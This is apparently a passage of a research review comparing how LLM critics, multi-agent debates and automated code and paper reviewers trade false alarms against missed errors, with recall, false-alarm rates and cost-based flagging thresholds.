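Tossing a coin for each function would score 25%. The measure penalises a critic that gives both functions the same verdict, so a critic that almost never flags anything can improve its score just by flagging more often. Recall and the false-alarm rate are more informative, and both can be calculated from the published results. Recall is the share of pairs judged correctly plus the share in which the system flagged both functions. The false-alarm rate is the share in which it flagged both plus the share in which it got both wrong.

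| System | Both functions right | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, single critic | 6.2% | 11.0% | 10.3% | 0.04 | +1.25 |
| GPT-3.5, courtroom | 15.6% | 24.8% | 23.5% | 0.04 | +0.70 |
| GPT-4o, single critic | 9.2% | 19.1% | 16.6% | 0.10 | +0.92 |
| GPT-4o, courtroom | 18.6% | 59.8% | 52.6% | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| GPT-4o, courtroom with trained defender | 12.0% | 20.9% | 15.9% | 0.19 | +0.90 |

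With GPT-4o, the courtroom roughly tripled both recall and false alarms. Precision was 0.53 with or without the roles, and it would be about 0.06 either way if only 5% of the functions were vulnerable. The small rise in d′ could easily be due to chance. The GPT-3.5 courtroom flagged vulnerable and safe functions at nearly the same rate, although Widyasari and colleagues recommend it as a cheaper system that outscores a single GPT-4o critic by 70%.

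Training just one role, the defender, moved the threshold substantially. Before training, the code author in that role proposed about two fixes for every claim it refuted. After training on examples from 50 pairs, it refuted about four claims for every fix it proposed. False alarms fell by about 70% and the number of vulnerabilities caught fell by about 65%, but d′ hardly changed. The courtroom then performed almost the same as a single critic, but used four calls instead of one.

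Widyasari and colleagues tested the defender's role more directly by removing the code author, who acts as the defender, from a version of the courtroom with a trained moderator. Without the defender, the system caught 78.2% of the vulnerable functions and flagged 73.6% of the safe ones. With the defender, those rates were 57.5% and 47.1%. Raising the threshold alone to get the same fall in false alarms would have left recall at about 53%. The defender may therefore have slightly improved the system's ability to tell vulnerable functions from safe ones, but the difference is only about 20 functions.

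Widyasari and colleagues also report that the system performed much worse without the moderator. The four figures for that test are identical to those for a different version of the system elsewhere in the paper, so they may be a copying mistake.

More discussion made the code author more likely to concede. Over three rounds, its ratio of proposed fixes to refutations rose from 1.7 to 3. The false-alarm rate rose from 47.1% to 56.1%, and recall rose from 57.5% to 63.2%. Another test used the code author's response as the verdict and counted any proposed fix as an admission that the function was vulnerable. That system flagged 96.8% of the safe functions, so an agent instructed to defend the code may still concede nearly every time.

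A courtroom that only reviews functions another system has already flagged can remove flags but not add them. *TitanCA* (2026) uses VulTrial this way and reports that it filters out false alarms. At the GPT-4o rates in the table, VulTrial would remove about 47% of the false alarms it received, but also about 40% of the real vulnerabilities. Its rates in *TitanCA* may be quite different because the security researcher agent there also receives evidence from earlier stages.

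### Harsh critics, testers and developers

A devil's advocate argues against whatever position another agent has taken. In GPTLens, which Widyasari and colleagues used as a comparison, a critic plays this role. An auditor reports vulnerabilities, and the critic, told to be harsh and to doubt the auditor's claims, scores each one. GPTLens flagged 61.8% of the safe functions with GPT-4o and 94.7% with GPT-3.5, far more than a single critic did, even though this setup should reduce false alarms.

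One likely reason is that the auditor ran twice and produced almost six claims per function, and a single surviving claim seems to have been enough to flag a function. Even if a critic rejected 80% of unfounded claims and its mistakes were independent, about 74% of safe functions with six such claims would still be flagged.

The scoring formula also limited the critic's influence. Correctness made up half of a claim's score, and the rest came from its severity and how much an attacker could profit from it. The system treated a claim as a vulnerability if it scored 5 or more out of 9. A claim with 3 for correctness and 8 for both severity and profit would score 5.5 and pass, even though the critic thought it was probably wrong.

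GPTLens may do better at its original task, checking smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the instruction to be harsh, because GPTLens made more calls and considered more claims than the single critic.

Tester and developer roles could work much like the security researcher and code author roles, since a tester looks for faults and a developer can explain why the code is sound. Widyasari and colleagues describe MuCoLD, a system in which a tester and a developer analyse code together. They left it out of their comparison because they lacked the materials to reproduce it, so their results do not show whether cooperative roles raise fewer false alarms than adversarial ones.

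### Experts with different sources

*Error Detection in Medical Note through Multi Agent Debate* (Maiga, Shah and Yilmaz, 2025) gave two agents different reference material. One could consult the Mayo Clinic's website and the other WebMD, a health site for the general public. They debated for two rounds whether a medical note contained an error. A judge then decided based on their arguments, without seeing the note or either website. All the agents were GPT-4o.

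In one example, a note listed a venous ulcer as the diagnosis for a woman with Crohn's disease. The Mayo Clinic agent argued that the wound's purplish border and dead tissue did not fit that diagnosis and suggested pyoderma gangrenosum, a skin disease associated with Crohn's. The WebMD agent saw some signs of a vein problem but also suggested pyoderma gangrenosum, and the judge correctly flagged the note as containing an error.

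The debate reached 78.8% accuracy on 500 notes, half of which had an inserted error. A single agent reached 72.6% using the Mayo Clinic's site and 70.2% using WebMD. Maiga and colleagues define a false positive as a correct note that the system flags, as this report does, but they publish only accuracy, not precision or recall.

Their accuracy figure is consistent with a wide range of false-alarm rates. With equal numbers of correct and faulty notes, an accuracy of 78.8% means recall is 57.6 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate, so the false-alarm rate could be from zero to 42%. For the Mayo Clinic agent, it could be from zero to 55%. The debate may therefore have raised either more or fewer false alarms than the single agent.

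A change of threshold could explain the whole gain. A critic that caught half the errors and flagged 5% of the correct notes would be 72.5% accurate, about the same as the Mayo Clinic agent. Moving it to a neutral threshold would raise its accuracy to about 79% without improving its discrimination, but it would also flag about 21% of the correct notes. A threshold change is plausible because the published expert prompt includes an instruction to presume a note is correct unless it has an obvious, significant error. A second expert may simply have given the judge more reasons to flag notes.

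The debate also differed from the single agent in more than its roles. It had access to two websites and cost about $30 per run, compared with about $5 for the single agent. Maiga and colleagues did not test one agent with both websites, which would have shown whether the debate added anything beyond the extra evidence. The debate also did not outperform a system with four roles (a user, a clinician, a medical expert and a moderator), which scored 74.6%, by a statistically significant margin.

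Extra calls alone did not help in the only test of their effect. Taking the most common of several sampled answers scored 64.0%, compared with 69.7% for a single answer to a similar prompt. Neither version could consult a website, so the test does not show how well repeated checks with the same sources would have worked.

The results for the websites are also hard to reconcile. When Maiga and colleagues chose which sites to use, they recorded an accuracy of 84% for the Mayo Clinic and 82% for WebMD, both higher than the finished debate's accuracy. They do not explain the difference, but an easier or smaller sample could account for it.

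Experts that use different sources can still make the same mistake. Accuracy was only 71.4% on pregnancy and obstetric cases. Maiga and colleagues found that the model misread some findings that are normal in pregnancy but would be worrying in other patients. Mistakes like these would produce false alarms if both experts made them.

### The last word

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested speaking order without giving the agents personas. Ten agents solved a problem, then each read the others' solutions and could change its answer. The order determined where each solution appeared in the text the others read.

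An arrangement called Truth Last puts the agents with the right answer last in the order. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on logic problems from 70.4% to 81.8%, and the largest gain for any model and task was 24.4 percentage points. But it requires knowing the right answer in advance, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues use it only to show how much order can matter.

Their practical method puts the agent whose answer agrees most with the others last. It raised the same model's accuracy on logic problems only to 72.0%. Across nine models and three tasks, it added between zero and 9.6 points to ordinary debate. A simple vote over independent answers did better in five of the 27 model-task combinations and tied in one.

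A further experiment suggests that coming last helps wrong answers as well as right ones. On a few questions, Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave a model up to 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions in different orders. The model tended to favour whichever kind came later. After 40 solutions of one kind, about 20 of the other could be enough to change the model's answer half the time.

These were reasoning problems, so the effect on error detection can only be inferred. Putting a defender last would probably reduce false alarms and increase misses, while putting an accuser last would do the opposite. To improve both rates with Truth Last, a system would have to put the defender last for correct work and the accuser last for faulty work, so it would need to know already whether the work was correct. Ordering by agreement avoids this problem, but if most of the critics raised the same false alarm,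 it would get the most influential position.

*Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tests debate on science, mathematics and image questions, and it also measures only accuracy. A gain in accuracy on such questions cannot show whether a role would make a critic flag correct work less often.

### How much of the gain belongs to roles

Each comparison below used the same underlying model with and without assigned roles, so mixing different models can't explain any of the results, but other things besides the roles also changed.

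| Comparison | Calls | Evidence | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, then AEGIS-D | 1, then up to 25 | same | 48%, then 36% |
| One medical expert, then a debate | several times the cost | a second website | not published |
| Single GPT-4o critic, then a courtroom | 1, then 4 | same | 17%, then 53% |
| Courtroom without a defender, then with one | 3, then 4 | same | 74%, then 47% |

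The defender comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of a role, and nearly all of that effect looks like a change of threshold. A team can make the same change with less compute by asking a single critic for stronger grounds before it flags an error. AEGIS-D gives better reason to think that roles can improve discrimination, because five specialised checks may reveal things that one general reading misses. But the number of calls, the exchange of arguments and the acceptance rule changed along with the roles, and no published figure separates the roles' contribution to the fall in false alarms.

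A fair test would replace the five specialised instructions with five copies of a general one and keep everything else the same. Sun and colleagues' 2×2 experiment seems to include this comparison. Comparing how many correct answers were rejected in each of the four conditions would show whether the roles reduce false alarms or only misses.

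## Which balance do automated reviewers of code and papers strike in use?

OpenAI tuned its code reviewer to miss some bugs so that developers would see fewer false alarms. Some tools that check research papers flag possible errors more freely and leave authors to decide which comments to use. Either choice can be right, because false alarms are a much bigger problem for some users than for others.

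### When a flag is worth raising

Suppose a missed error does k times as much harm as a false alarm, and an item has probability p of containing an error. Passing the item costs k × p on average, and flagging it costs 1 − p. Flagging is therefore better when

p > 1 / (1 + k).

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful (k = 1), a critic should flag an item only when it is more likely than not to contain an error. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm (k = 20), the critic should flag any item with more than a 1/21 chance, or about 4.8%, of containing an error.

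These percentages are cut-offs for flagging a single item. Precision across all flagged items is higher because most of them exceed the cut-off. The next table applies the rule to the example critic from the first section, which has a discrimination (d′) of 2.12. The critic reads 1,000 items, 50 of which contain an error, and the bell-curve assumptions hold.

| | Best threshold for k = 1 | Best threshold for k = 20 |
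|---|---|---|
| Threshold c | +1.39 | −0.02 |
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 19 | 43 |
| False alarms | 7 | 142 |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Total harm if k is really 1 | 38 | 149 |
| Total harm if k is really 20 | about 630 | about 280 |

A routine code reviewer belongs near the first column because tests or users will reveal many of the bugs it misses, developers can usually fix them later, and someone has to read every comment it makes. A safety check on changes that could expose medical records belongs nearer the second, because fixing the code later would not undo a leak. The value of 20 is only an illustration, and a team would have to estimate its own.

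The more sensitive setting also helps only if people read the flags. If they grow tired of false alarms and read only two in five flags, chosen at random, they will catch about 17 of the 50 errors, fewer than with the less sensitive setting.

### What developers of code reviewers report

OpenAI chose high precision for this reason. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers will bypass a noisy reviewer, so they accepted somewhat lower recall to keep developers' trust. Their reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. They value a comment by a formula close to the rule above, but they also count the time a person spends checking it. With S for the harm that a correct comment prevents, V for the cost of checking and A for the damage from a false alarm, a comment is worth posting when

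p > (V + A) / (S + A).

If S is 20 and V and A are each 1, the cut-off is 2/21, or about 9.5%, twice what the simpler rule gives. If a fix saves no more than the checking takes, no comment is worth posting, even one that is certain to be correct. That fits their remark that a typo in a personal notebook may not deserve a comment.

Developers can move the threshold with written guidelines, from reporting only the most critical problems to reporting as many as possible. CriticGPT's search offered a similar choice. Developers cannot get both more critical problems caught and fewer false alarms by moving the threshold, but Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 achieved both when it could read the whole code base and run code, instead of seeing only the proposed change.

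OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. It accepts some false alarms from automated checks in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. These false alarms take none of a developer's time, although they can teach the model to write overcautious code.

OpenAI's post describes one specially trained reviewer and no second agent that confirms its findings. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents search a pull request in parallel, and the system verifies the suspected bugs before posting them. The product's documentation, *Code Review*, adds that each agent looks for a different class of problem and that the verification step checks each suspected bug against the code's actual behavior.

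Searching in parallel works like the "any" rule for combining critics, since one agent's suspicion is enough to list a bug. The verification step then raises the threshold again. If the searchers found 80 of 100 bugs and raised 100 false alarms, and the verifier kept 90% of the real bugs and 20% of the false alarms, developers would see 72 real bugs and 20 false alarms. Precision would rise from 0.44 to 0.78, but the verifier would discard eight real bugs. Anthropic publishes no figures for either step, so the actual number of bugs lost is unknown.

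Customers can adjust the balance. They can require claims about the code's behaviour to cite a file and line, which is a form of evidence gating, or limit the number of minor comments. For reviews on a developer's own machine, the lowest effort level reports only the highest-confidence findings, while higher levels cover more but raise more false alarms.

### Comments acted on and comments that are right

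All the results from these deployments are self-reported, and none measures precision. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments. An author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is too small to matter, or accept a wrong one because the change is harmless and a model will make it. The share of comments that authors act on could therefore be higher or lower than precision.

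The share was 46% for pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex and 53% for those written by people. The reviewer may raise more false alarms on Codex's code, or authors may care less about the problems it finds there. Trębacz and colleagues also report that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive, but people who react may differ from those who don't.

At Anthropic, engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. This suggests high precision if they judged every finding, but busy engineers may ignore wrong findings without marking them. If they marked only one in ten of the wrong findings, nearly 10% of all findings could be wrong.

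The reviewer flags problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 per pull request, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, averaging 0.5. These shares don't give recall or a false-alarm rate, because the number of pull requests that contained a bug is unknown.

### Looking for errors in published papers

Independent researchers have measured both the precision and the recall of automated reviewers of research papers, though rarely on the same errors. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT from 83 papers in ten fields, with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged in a correction, a retraction or a public reply. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%.

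The recall figure is well supported, but the precision figure is a lower limit because Son and colleagues counted every flag that didn't match an acknowledged error as false, even if it pointed to another real mistake. The two percentages imply that o3 found about 19 of the errors and raised about 300 other flags, or three to four per paper.

Some of those flags may have been right. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker on 2,500 published AI papers. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor. They checked 316 of the reported mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. If the SPOT papers contained as many small mistakes, o3 could have found some of them. Son and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because experts who read some of the models' reports found misunderstandings typical of students. However, Son and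 colleagues did not check every unmatched flag.

Bianchi and colleagues' checker also uses a confirmation step. One copy of GPT-5 looks for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, and a second removes false positives. The 316 reports came from 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so precision may be lower on other papers. The checker's recall was 60% on 90 mistakes that the researchers planted in copies of five of their own papers. Natural mistakes may be easier or harder to find than planted ones, so the precision and recall figures should not be read as one point on a precision-recall curve.

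The checker reported at least one problem in 99.2% of the papers. Most individual reports were right, but a journal that rejected every paper with a reported problem would reject almost all of them.

Newer systems find more errors, but the size of the improvement is hard to establish. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested their tool on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The tool found 26 (89.7%), while a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%). The tool splits a paper into sections, gives the harder ones more computation, then merges the reports and checks them with a web search.

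These figures are not comparable with o3's 21.1%, which covers all kinds of error, including duplicated images. On equations and proofs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors within four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also graded more leniently than the original test, giving credit for any logically equivalent description of an error. They report no precision for their tool.

Recall also depends on how many passages a model may flag. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors in machine-learning papers, each undermining a main claim, then asked models for a ranked list of suspicious passages. GPT-5's first three passages included the error in 19.2% of cases and its first ten in 39.1%. A person who checked the first ten passages instead of the first three would read up to 35 more passages for each additional error found.

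Combining systems also catches more errors but produces more findings to check. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The eleven systems in his results reported 3,641 findings in total, counting duplicates, or about 364 per paper. Litvak did not check whether the findings that didn't match planted errors were correct.

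A reviewer that reports more findings does not always catch more errors. GPT-5.5 without reasoning reported 704 findings and caught 66 errors, while with high reasoning effort it reported 512 and caught 71.

### Clean copies and false flags

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve systems for both missed errors and false flags. They planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, and gave the systems both the altered copies and the originals. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of flags on the unaltered papers that were clearly false, so it is close to 1 minus precision and differs from the false-alarm rate used in this report. Measuring that rate would require papers without errors, and most flags on the unaltered papers appeared to identify real errors.

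| System | Planted errors found, astrophysics | Flags clearly false, astrophysics | Planted errors found, machine learning | Flags clearly false, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13% |

Skepthical, the researchers' own system, checks calculations by running code, some of the mathematics with algebra software, and citations by reading the cited papers. Its percentages amount to only about seven clearly false flags in 30 papers.

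The machine-learning results for GPT-5.5 also show that precision can fall while the critic improves. The detailed prompt reduced false flags from 12 to 9 and raised recall by 17 points. But total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose. Most of the drop came from general comments, which are rarely wrong.

Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general comments. Using a single threshold for all kinds of comment would therefore be a poor choice.

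These low rates depend on the grading method. Language models decided which comments counted as clear flags and whether most of those flags were right, and doubtful cases did not count as false. Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical flags, which may favour Skepthical. The only human check of the grading covered the planted errors in one paper.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* can also give only a lower limit on precision for mathematics papers that their authors later corrected, because the authors may not have listed every error. Its verifiers missed about 40% of the known errors, even with eight readings per paper.

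### Conferences and journals

Conferences have mostly asked people for their opinions of AI reviews rather than checking whether the reviews' findings were correct. The AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which drafts a review, criticises the draft for unsupported claims and then revises it. The reviews contained no score or recommendation.

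In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones on a five-point scale for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors themselves (by 0.22). These ratings fit a critic with a low threshold for flagging problems, but they would also fit one with better recall and poor judgement of importance.

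Google offered its tool to authors before they submitted to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Over 90% of survey respondents found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML called it mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors know their own paper and can dismiss a false objection quickly, whereas a missed error may lead to a retraction, so k is high for them and even an unreliable review can be useful. More than a third of the ICML respondents said the tool had found a theoretical problem that took over an hour to fix.

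Readers of public reviews seem less forgiving. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, put a reviewer called OpenAIReview online and collected votes on its comments. Likes outnumbered dislikes by only 1.44 to 1, and most complaints were about false positives and trivial points. In a separate test on conference papers, the same system with GPT-5.5 made an average of 22 comments on poorly received papers and 16 on the best received. The number of comments is therefore somewhat informative about a paper's quality, but even good papers get many.

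Economics journals are using a commercial checker called Refine. One of its creators claims that it finds problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals have already read, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026). He gave no figure for how many of its reports are wrong.

American Economic Association journals will use Refine on papers that have been invited for revision or are close to it, and not to screen submissions in bulk (Rousseau 2026, *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*). Authors receive the comments and address those they find useful. Under these rules a false alarm wastes some of an author's reading time, so a low threshold for flagging errors is reasonable. If editors rejected papers because of the same comments, a false alarm could keep a paper from being published, and the threshold would need to be much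 higher.

### Why recall is rarely known in use

Users can say which flags are wrong, but nobody counts the errors that went unflagged. Anthropic tunes its code reviewer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to posted comments. These reactions help identify false alarms but provide no direct information about bugs the reviewer missed, so tuning on them alone could keep raising the threshold for commenting without anyone noticing that more bugs are missed.

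OpenAI estimated recall on bugs that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The estimate is probably too high for bugs in general, because the test is unlikely to include bugs that both versions tend to miss. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, which is better evidence about misses, but they give no numbers. They warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

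Planted errors give a known total, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In the psychology papers, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system asked about it. He suggests estimating the number of real errors of each kind by dividing the number found by the detection rate on planted ones. If a system catches 10% of the planted errors of one kind, there are probably ten times as many real errors of that kind as it finds. The method fails for any kind that no system can detect.

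A team could also have people read a random sample of the work its reviewer passed. With the example critic's original threshold and a 5% base rate, 10 of the 865 items it passes contain an error. People who carefully read 100 of those items would find about one missed error, too few to distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 60%.
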